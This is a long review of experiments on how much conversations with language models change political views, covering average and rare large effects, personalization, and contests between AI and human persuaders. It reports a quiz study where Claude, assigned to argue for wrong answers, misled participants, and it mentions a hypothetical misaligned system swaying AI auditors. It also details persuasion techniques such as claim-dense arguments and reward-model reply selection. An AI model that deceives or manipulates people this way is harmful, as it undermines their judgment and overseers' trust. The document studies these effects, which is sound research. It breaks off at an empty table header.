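# Personalized persuasion by language models: what the experiments show about rare, large effects

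## What would a rare, large effect of AI persuasion look like?

Since 2023, researchers have run randomized experiments to measure how much a conversation with a large language model changes what people think or do. Participants have talked with a model about immigration, presidential candidates, fraud in the 2020 US election and whether to donate to Save the Children. Most of the papers report the average effect across everyone who had the conversation.

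Much of the worry about AI persuasion, though, concerns rare cases rather than averages, such as a person who leaves a chat with a wholly different view of the world, or the one success in ten thousand that happens to involve somebody with power. Statisticians call the far end of a distribution its tail. A *tail effect* is a rare outcome far larger than the average, either because one person changes a great deal or because the change has very large consequences.

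### A typical experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports one of the largest sets of these experiments, with 76,977 participants in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The procedure was close to standard. Adults on a paid survey site passed a short writing test, read a consent form and received one political issue. They rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100 and wrote a few lines explaining the rating. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a group. Those in the treatment group exchanged text messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the same statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

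Other experiments vary the control condition, the belief scale or the length of the conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so both groups talked to an AI but only the treatment group heard an argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) measured belief on a scale from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true") and used a three-round conversation.

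Ratings drift even when nobody argues, and comparison with a control group removes that drift from the estimated effect. Someone who carelessly clicked 95 will probably click a lower number the second time. Control participants in Costello and colleagues' studies discussed only a neutral topic, yet their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 1 per cent in one study and 3 per cent in the other. If the model always argues against the participant's starting view, drift back towards the middle looks just like persuasion. For this reason, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) does not treat before-and-after scores as clean causal estimates.

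The main result is the *average treatment effect*, which is the mean outcome of people randomly assigned to the persuasive conversation minus the mean outcome of those who were not. If the treated group ends on 54 and the control group on 44, the effect is 10 percentage points. A *percentage point* (pp) is one point on the 0 to 100 scale or, when the outcome is yes or no, one person in a hundred. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation made participants 12.8 points more likely to sign a petition, or about 13 extra signatures for every hundred people. Some teams also measure the outcome again weeks or months later. *Retention* is the share of the immediate effect that remains.

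Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, points out that the evidence on AI persuasion comes largely from surveys in which researchers assign people to overtly persuasive chats, which a chatbot in ordinary life cannot do.

### Ten people, one average

Every participant has two possible outcomes, the rating they would give after the conversation, Y(1), and the rating they would give without it, Y(0). The *individual effect* is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it directly, because the same person cannot both have the conversation and not have it. Researchers can still estimate the average effect by assigning people at random, since the two groups then differ only by chance in everything except the conversation. Variation in individual effects from person to person is called *effect heterogeneity*. Researchers can describe part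 of this variation by estimating the average effect within a subgroup, such as people over sixty. *Causal Inference* (2025) calls this the conditional average treatment effect.

Suppose we could see the ratings that ten invented people would give both with and without the conversation, which is impossible with real people. The table shows each person's rating without the conversation and three different sets of effects the conversation might have on them.

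| Person | Rating without the conversation | Effect if all move alike | Effect if one person moves | Effect if people vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | +10 | +100 | 0 |
| Ben | 20 | +10 | 0 | +40 |
| Carla | 30 | +10 | 0 | +30 |
| Dev | 35 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Ewa | 40 | +10 | 0 | +25 |
| Femi | 50 | +10 | 0 | +20 |
| Gita | 55 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hugo | 60 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Ines | 70 | +10 | 0 | −20 |
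| Jon | 80 | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| **Mean** | **44** | **+10** | **+10** | **+10** |

The average treatment effect is 10 points whether the conversation moves all ten people a little or converts Ann completely and leaves the other nine unchanged. It can also be 10 points when the conversation pushes Dev and Ines the wrong way, if the others move far enough to offset them.

*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) illustrates this pattern in general with four graphs that have the same average effect. In the last graph, the effect is zero for most units and large for a few. In the paper's example of a drug trial, a doctor expects a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points, say from 30 to 55 per cent. Each patient either lives or dies, so this average combines different effects on different patients. Of a thousand patients, perhaps 300 would live either way, 450 would die either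 way, and the drug would save the remaining 250. The drug could also save 350 and kill 100, which gives the same average.

Signing a petition works the same way. A person either signs or doesn't, so an average effect of 12.8 percentage points means that the conversation changed the decision of roughly one person in eight (more, if it put others off signing) and made no difference to the rest. Effects concentrated in a minority of people are therefore ordinary, and signing a petition is not an extreme outcome. A tail effect has to be both rare and far larger than the average.

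The average effect limits how many people can have moved a long way, but far too loosely to rule out rare, large effects. If a conversation moves people 10 points on average and moves nobody backwards, at most one person in ten can have moved 100 points, and at most one in five can have moved 50 or more. If one person in ten thousand moved the full 100 points, that would be five thousand people among fifty million adults, but it would add only one hundredth of a point to the average, much less than the margin of error in any of these experiments.

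### Where a tail could lie

The table shows a tail *across people*: most are hardly moved and a few go very far. The frequency of large changes can differ even where averages do not differ much. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Models shifted average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, yet arguing against the theory produced more large changes. (A large change between two ratings is not quite a large individual effect, since some of those people would have drifted anyway.)

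Large effects could also be rare across attempts. The same person might be unmoved by one conversation and persuaded by another, on a different day or with a different opening. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, stress that each reply depends on what the participant has just written, so every conversation takes its own course. Conversations also differ by design in the model, its instructions, and their *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive in their UK experiments, the average effect was 15.9 points, against 9.4 across all conditions. The difference is real but not enormous, and the 15.9-point average could combine a few very large effects with many failures.

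A persuader who can pick the best of several attempts benefits when those attempts vary. Hackenburg and colleagues used this on a small scale within conversations. At each turn, a language model wrote at least twelve possible replies. A second model, called a *reward model*, scored how persuasive each reply was likely to be and selected the one to send.

The last place a large effect could occur is *across consequences*, where nobody's opinion needs to move unusually far. A ten-point shift may move a person from mild opposition to mild support. That has few consequences for most people, but it may have large ones if the person is a juror in a case that requires unanimity or a finance director with a transfer to approve. Hackenburg and colleagues mention close elections and the people who audit AI systems, whose judgment a system with bad aims might try to sway. The tail in such cases comes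 from how power and responsibility are distributed, and may have little to do with psychology.

These possibilities differ in how large an effect they allow. On an agreement scale from 0 to 100, no individual effect can exceed 100 points, and someone who would otherwise have answered 70 can rise by at most 30. The same limit applies to each attempt, however persuasive it is. Researchers plan for this limit. For their first conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support, so that answers would not already be clustered near one end. Costello and colleagues kept only participants who started above 50, which left everyone room to fall by at least 50 points. The ends of the scale can still distort comparisons. In the 2026 experiments, which compared AI with human persuaders, AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people who started low on the scale (at the 25th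 percentile) and 3.7 points among those who started high (at the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues note that part of this difference may arise because people who started high had less room to move.

An unbounded tail can exist only in the consequences of persuasion, because attitude ratings stop at the top of the scale. Two people may both answer 100 even though one would sign a petition for the cause and the other would go to prison for it. Experiments on behaviour usually limit what participants can do too, for good ethical reasons. In the fundraising experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give away at most a £1 bonus.

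### What "personalized" can mean

Much of the concern about extreme effects rests on the idea that a model can tailor its arguments to the individual. People use the term "personalized persuasion" for three different things, and an experiment on one may reveal little about the others.

In *tailoring from a profile*, the persuader knows facts about the person before the conversation starts. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), Americans debated a live opponent, either GPT-4 or another human. In some conditions the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Profiles can also be psychological. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* includes a test of iPhone advertisements written for more and less extraverted people.

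*Tailoring from stated reasons* starts from what a person says they believe and why. Costello and colleagues asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory in their own words, with the evidence for it. The model received this description as the opening message, along with the participant's rating, and responded to that evidence. It did not need to know the participant's age or party. Two people who believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons would get different rebuttals.

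*Responsive dialogue* is a conversation in which the model answers what the person has just said, whether or not it has a profile of them. It differs from a *static message*, a fixed persuasive text that people only read.

In the strict sense, *personalization* means giving the model information about the person, or training it on such information, so that it can adapt its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues did both. They put the participant's rating and reasons into the model's instructions. They also used personal data in *post-training*, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text, where they added nine further items, including age, ideology and trust in AI. Their comparison group also had a responsive dialogue, so they measured only the gain from the model knowing more at the outset of a conversation in which people may volunteer much of the same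 information anyway. They measured the gain from conversation over a static message separately, using a 200-word text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) suggests that differing definitions may explain some of the conflict among published findings on personalization.

Tailoring also depends on people differing in which arguments persuade them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the journal version of the debate study, describes the underlying assumption that different groups respond differently to the same input. If argument A moves everyone 12 points and argument B moves everyone 8, the persuader should use A on everyone, and knowing the person doesn't help. If A instead moves half the people 20 points and the rest not at all, and B does the reverse, using either argument on everyone averages 10 points, while perfect matching averages 20. But a few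 people can be moved far more than the rest even when tailoring doesn't help. Ann, for example, might be easy to persuade with any argument. The persuader would then gain nothing from tailoring the argument to her but a great deal from targeting, the separate skill of choosing whom to talk to.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) was an early statement of the worry that personalized persuasion at scale would reduce costs and "cut nearly all humans out of the persuasion process". Until recently, holding a separate conversation with each of a million people required a large staff. If one conversation in a million produces an extreme outcome, the UK experiments, with their 76,977 participants, would most likely not have contained a single case, but a billion conversations would contain about a thousand. The open question is whether individual dialogue could make targeted, high-impact persuasion cheap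 enough to raise the frequency of such outcomes.

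## How far does one conversation with a language model move people on average?

In the largest set of experiments so far, a single conversation with a language model raised people's agreement with a political statement by an average of 9.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues published this figure, from their UK experiments, in *Science* in December 2025. It averages over a deliberately varied set of models, issues and methods.

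The researchers ran three experiments, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. The reported total of 76,977 counts many people more than once. The accounts on Prolific, the survey site that supplied the participants, belong to 42,357 different people. The repeats matter little for an average, but the smaller number is more appropriate when looking for rare individuals who respond very strongly.

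The study used 19 models, from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time. They argued for positions on 707 issues, balanced between left and right. For each conversation, the model also received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to use stories, show that other people agree, appeal to the participant's moral values, or present a lot of facts and evidence.

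The 9.4-point average includes people who already agreed with the statement, whose ratings had little room to rise. Among participants who disagreed at the start, the average effect was 15.2 points overall and 26.1 points in the conversations the researchers had predicted would be most persuasive.

Prolific's users are not a cross-section of the UK, but weighting them to match its population by age, sex and education left the key results practically the same. Fewer than 4 in 100 people dropped out after random assignment, and the key results also held when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

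### Conversation against a page of text

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model instead of having a conversation with one. The message from GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points and the one from GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Talking with GPT-4o raised agreement by 2.94 points more than reading its message, and talking with GPT-4.5 by 3.60 points more. The messages therefore had about two thirds of the effect of the conversations.

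Even the remaining third may not come from responsiveness. A nine-minute chat usually contains more text and more arguments than a 200-word message, and the experiment changed the amount of text and the format together. Comparing the chat with a static text of the same length and density would separate the two effects.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that, on controversial issues in the United States, interaction designed to make people think harder about an issue was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this with their own result and note that the earlier finding came from a smaller study. The two results may not conflict, since a small experiment can easily miss a gain of three points. On average, then, dialogue looks modestly more persuasive than a static message.

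### Why facts seem to matter

Of the eight sets of instructions, the one that called for facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be persuasive. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

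Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether facts explained the difference by having GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from more than 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769 claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a test sample. The researchers compared the average number of claims under each set of instructions with participants' average opinion afterwards. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (uncertainty range 0.23 to 0.38).

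That number is a slope across eight sets of instructions, so it does not measure the effect of adding one more fact to a given conversation. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model that gives more evidence probably also changes its tone and structure.

Taken at face value, the slope of 0.30 points per claim explains little of the average effect. A typical conversation contained 5.6 claims, which would account for about 1.7 of the 9.4 points. The slope explains more of the difference between typical conversations and those chosen for maximum persuasion, which contained 22.5 claims on average. The 17 extra claims would account for about 5 points of the observed 6.5-point difference.

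Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between all the conditions in the experiments, such as different models or instructions. We can't directly infer from this why some people move further than others.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than a cause of the persuasion.

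### Two persuaders pulling in opposite directions

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could change people's support for candidates in a national election, which is harder to change than their views on policy issues. Their paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, appeared in *Nature* in the same month. Participants in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and they knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The US conversations lasted three rounds of messages, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers.

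Before and after the conversation, participants rated their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 (fully for one) to 100 (fully for the other). In Canada and Poland, some of the models had instructions to avoid facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Half the gap | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | 1.4 | not tested |
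| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

The Polish 9.9 and the British 9.4 look like the same result, but they measure different things. In the three election experiments everybody talked to a persuader. The figure for Canada is the mean preference of people who heard the case for Poilievre minus the mean preference of people who heard the case for Carney. Call those means P and C, and let N be the mean that the same population would have reached with no persuasion at all. Then

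P − C = (P − N) + (N − C).

The gap is the sum of two effects, one in each direction. Half the gap is their average, the closest counterpart to the British figure. The experiments cannot show how much each effect contributes to the gap, because nobody measured N.

Changes in stated vote in the US give a rough idea. After talking with the pro-Harris model, about 2.1 more participants in every hundred said they would vote for Harris than had said so before. The gap in Harris's vote between the two groups was larger, 3.1 in every hundred, because the pro-Trump model was pulling the other way. (The before-and-after change may include some drift.)

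A fourth experiment by Lin and colleagues, about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, made both kinds of comparison. Among strong opponents of the measure, a conversation making the case for it raised support by 14.8 points relative to a control group. People with less extreme views heard the case for one side or the other, and the gap between those two groups was 22.7 points. That gap combines the effects of two opposing conversations, which average about 11 points each, so it doesn't show that moderates were more persuadable than strong opponents. Neither figure is precise, because the experiment included only 99 strong opponents and 193 moderates.

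The same confusion affects comparisons with advertising. Vargiu and Nai say the US conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points, while political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Halving the gaps in stated vote gives about 1.5 points for Harris and 1.1 for Trump, which is still more than an advert achieves, but by a much smaller factor. Science in Poland reports effects about four times those of traditional advertising. It also reports a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model, but those voters had the most room to move.

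A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), as the manuscript was then called, gave a plausible reason why Americans were so much harder to persuade than Canadians or Poles. Presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and opinions of Trump in particular have a reputation for being immovable. Another referee asked whether a committed supporter's drop from 100 to 98 means anything. The figures on stated votes partly answer this by showing that the conversations changed the declared choice of at least a few people in a hundred.

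Instructing the model to avoid facts cut the gap by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, more than half in both countries. This fits the British finding well, from the opposite direction, since it involved taking facts away. But it is also an effect of instructions, and a model barred from mentioning evidence could be worse at conversation in other ways.

### AI against human persuaders

Whether nine points is a lot depends partly on how far a person could have moved people in the same chat. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. In the experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and were offered money for correct ones. Some worked alone. The others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned a bonus for persuading them. For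 each question, only the chat partner saw a label indicating whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent when a human partner did. Those percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so a better baseline is the score of people who worked alone, which was 70.2 per cent. Honest advice raised the score to 82.4 per cent with Claude and 78.0 per cent with a human partner. Dishonest advice from Claude lowered it by 15 points, to 55.1 per cent, and dishonest advice from a human lowered it about half as much, to 62.4 per cent.

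Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 by the tenth, as compliance with Claude fell by roughly one point per question. People seemed to learn from catching Claude out. Compliance dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent after a question on which Claude had argued for the wrong answer and the quiz taker had remained confident of the right one. The same experience with a human partner made no detectable difference. This decline would matter for a persuader that depends on repeated contact with the same person.

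In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues found that another model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at misleading people.

A bonus gives people a reason to try but does not make them good at persuasion, so Hackenburg and colleagues recruited skilled persuaders for their 2026 experiments. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. One group of persuaders came from a tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed over four rounds, and roughly the best tenth went on to compete against the AI. Another group consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third group came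 from a UK fundraising firm, whose canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

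Skill clearly counts. Debaters achieved nearly twice the effect of random members of the public. But AI beat every group, with an average effect of 13.9 points in the experiments with debaters and members of the public. (This is higher than the 9.4 points of 2025, probably because the models were newer and all had instructions to use information.)

Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human persuader. A lead of a few points on the scale can mean a much larger difference in the share of people who cross its midpoint.

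During the coaching, debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more checkable claims. Their effect on listeners rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points.

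That is about 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the slope in the 2025 experiments. Later facts may add less than earlier ones. The slowdown also changed more than the number of claims. Participants found the slower AI more human but less enjoyable to talk to, and felt that it understood them less. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell most, which supports an explanation based on information.

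Liu and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that Claude sounded more certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people complied more when it did. In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders did and still outperformed them. The amount of text does not clearly explain the quiz results, though. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders 14, but when Liu and colleagues tested amount and wording together, only words like "completely" clearly helped explain Claude's lead. DeepSeek wrote about 51 words per question and still had no significant overall advantage.

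The spread among persuaders is as relevant to rare successes as their average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, with a second estimate for debaters who returned after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Persuaders within a group differed little, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 points. Each estimate averages over many conversations, so it could hide an extraordinary result in a single one.

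### Why the comparisons disagree

In some comparisons, AI is no more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between models and people. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with an uncertainty range from −0.05 to 0.09. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in Hebrew in which models were as persuasive as human partners, even though users knew they were talking to AI.

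The results in the meta-analysis vary a good deal around the average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of this variation reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest is chance. The seven studies include an early version of the quiz experiment and the debates of Salvi and colleagues.

Format is probably the biggest difference. Seven of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis were between single static messages, and in five of those the messages were under 200 words. A model limited to one short text can't make many more claims than a human can. If AI's advantage comes from making more claims, it should tie with humans in this format, just as the slowed-down AI tied with the coached debaters.

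The models were also old. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. All five used static messages, so the effect of an older model is hard to separate from the effect of the format. A statistical model that included language model, format and topic estimated that, relative to human persuaders, language models did about half a standard deviation worse with static messages than in dialogue. But it also implied that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that twelve results are too few to support so many explanations.

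The results disagree partly because the studies measured different outcomes. In two of the twelve comparisons, people rated how effective a message seemed, which may have little to do with whether it changed their minds. Persuading someone of a quiz answer, where the persuader can supply a missing fact, also differs from changing their view on immigration.

The 2026 experiments used the most skilled human persuaders of any of the studies and still found a clear win for AI, while older studies with less skilled persuaders found ties. Differences in human skill cannot explain this pattern, because better opponents should shrink AI's lead, as they did within the 2026 experiments. Newer models and free-flowing dialogue must have outweighed the extra skill.

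The rules of the 2026 contest favoured the AI in one respect. Human persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of their conversations, but it also meant they had to write every message from scratch. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers would send more text with less typing, and might do better than these debaters did.

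## How much does tailoring to the individual add?

In the largest set of experiments, giving a language model information about the person it was talking to added about half a point, on the 0 to 100 scale, to a persuasive effect of eight or nine points. Smaller studies report bigger gains. The far more striking figure of 81 per cent, which several papers cite, comes from comparing AI with human debaters, so it measures more than the value of the personal data.

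### Where the 81 per cent comes from

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports on 900 Americans who each took part in one online debate. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer then randomly assigned them a side to argue. The debate allowed four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Afterwards participants rated the proposition again.

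The experiment had 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant, and either had or lacked six demographic facts about the person. The topics fell into three groups, according to how strongly people tend to feel about them.

The researchers estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants would agree more with the other side after the debate. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) The percentages below are relative to debating a human who knew nothing about the participant.

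| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

If half the people who debated a human ended above some level of agreement, their odds of doing so were 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2 per cent makes them 1.812 to 1, a probability of 64.4 per cent. The article gives the same figure as a more intuitive version of its result, but uses it to compare pairs of people, one who debated GPT-4 with personal data and one who debated a human without such data. When one of the two ended up agreeing more with their opponent, it was the person who debated GPT-4 about 64.4 per cent of the time. The figure excludes ties, which are easy to get on a five-step scale. It is therefore neither the share of people GPT-4 persuaded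 nor the share of all comparisons it won.

The 81.2 per cent increase in odds reflects both replacing the human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. GPT-4's odds were 1.219 times the baseline without the data and 1.812 times the baseline with it. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent.

Even that number is very uncertain. For the direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4, the article gives only a P value of 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100. That P value implies an interval of roughly +2 to +117 per cent, so the data could have made almost no difference or more than doubled the odds.

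Effects detected in a sample this small also tend to be overestimates. Each version of GPT-4 debated 150 people. Given the precision that the P value implies, an estimated increase had to be about 46 per cent or more to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the true increase were 10 per cent, any statistically significant increase would have been a large overestimate.

Debating also seems to have hardened people's views. Participants tended to move towards the side they had just argued, except when they faced GPT-4 with access to their personal data. The human opponents used as the baseline were therefore not persuasive themselves. It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. The researchers found no meaningful difference in style between the arguments it wrote with and without the data. They suggest that it raised different issues, but call the mechanism a very open question.

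Some later papers misreport the comparison with human opponents. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, name the human baseline correctly in their introduction, although they call 64.4 per cent a "success rate". In their sample-size calculation, they describe the 81.2 per cent as an "increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization", which omits the human opponent and confuses odds with probability. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, write that GPT-4 beat its human opponent in roughly two-thirds of trials, which leaves out the ties.

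The mistake could lead researchers to plan studies that are too small. Dalmiere and colleagues convert the 81.2 per cent into an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations, but the same formula turns 49 per cent into 0.22. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a team trying to detect the gain from personal data would need more than twice as many people as it would calculate from the wrong figure.

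For their own experiment, Dalmiere and colleagues picked the ten political issues on which opinions had shifted most in the debate study, and had 835 people read texts about them. Texts that GPT-4 had personalized changed opinions no more than neutral texts did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). This shows that a model can have a profile of the reader and still fail to persuade, but not how much the personalization added, because the team did not test unpersonalized texts by GPT-4.

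### Comparing a model with itself

The cleanest way to measure the value of personal data is to give it to a model in some conversations and withhold it in others. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in three ways in their 2025 UK experiments.

The simplest way to personalize was to add the participant's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. Another was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to imitate example conversations. For the personalized version, the examples came with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine further facts about them. The third method used a reward model to choose each reply. The personalized reward model had all of this information about the participant, both in training and when scoring replies in live conversations.

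Averaged over all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the persuasive effect, which was 8.5 points without it, an increase of about 5 per cent. None of the methods added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, about five times the average gain from personalization.

The gain from tailoring is probably real, and it is small on average. But the average would be the same if one person in a hundred gained 43 points and everyone else gained nothing.

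In their Polish election experiment, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of personalization by removing it. The standard model received information on how the participant intended to vote, how strongly they preferred one candidate, how likely they were to vote and which issue they cared about most, along with their written views on that issue. For another group of participants, the researchers withheld all of this and told the model to deliver a generic message.

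With personalization, the gap between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other was 9.9 points. Without it, the gap was 1.6 points smaller, with an interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger. The gap combines persuasion in two directions, so these numbers must be halved to compare them with the British ones. On that scale, personalization added about 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +3.0. The British estimate of 0.43 is within that range, but so is a gain several times larger. Each strategy had only about 530 participants, though the effect of telling the model to avoid facts was still clearly detectable, because it cut the gap by 7.7 points.

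The Polish results on turnout are harder to interpret. Among supporters of Trzaskowski, the personalized model that argued for him raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points. Removing personalization lowered that effect by 5.2 points (interval 1.0 to 9.4), which eliminated it. Among supporters of Nawrocki, however, the model that argued for him did 4.5 points better without personalization (interval −1.1 to +10.0). A general benefit from tailoring should have appeared in both camps. Tailoring may mobilize some voters and put others off, but with groups this small the difference may well be noise.

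### Larger gains in smaller studies

Two studies from 2026 report larger effects on attitudes. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people in China talk with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3 about genetically modified food. The researchers gave the model each participant's demographic details, their views on the risks of such food, both, or neither.

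Attitudes became more favourable in every group, by an average of 0.85 points on a 7-point scale. Every group talked with the chatbot, so some of this change could be drift. Providing both demographic details and risk views added a further 0.19 points (P = 0.031). Demographic details alone added 0.06 points and risk views alone 0.11, neither statistically significant. This evidence is modest because testing three versions of personalization gives a fair chance that at least one will look successful by luck. A standard correction for three tests would require a P value below about 0.017.

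Xi and colleagues also conclude that the combined profile worked mainly for people who already saw the food as relatively safe. It added 0.26 points in that group and 0.16 among people who saw more risk. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, but the difference between the two is smaller than their uncertainty, so the results don't establish that the groups responded differently.

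The most unusual form of tailoring used involuntary signals. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received a summary of how these measures had varied during the latest exchange. Participants learned about this only after their second conversation.

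Across all four conversations, access to the signals moved attitudes 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07. People moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53 per cent) and in 12 of 46 without them (26 per cent). Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when it had the signals. Once they knew, the difference fell to 0.33 points, though the later conversations might have differed for other reasons, such as fatigue.

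Along with the signals, the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. The researchers removed both the signals and the instructions in the other conversations. On average, 68 per cent of the chatbot's replies in a conversation contained a question when it had both, compared with 92 per cent when it had neither. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and makes more assertions might be more persuasive even without data on the person's pulse. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's signals would help to show whether the match between signals and person matters.

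Converting these results to a 0 to 100 scale makes them easier to compare with the larger experiments. The conversion treats each step on a 7-point scale as one sixth of the full range, which is only a rough equivalence.

| Study | Participants in the experiments | Gain from personalization (points out of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
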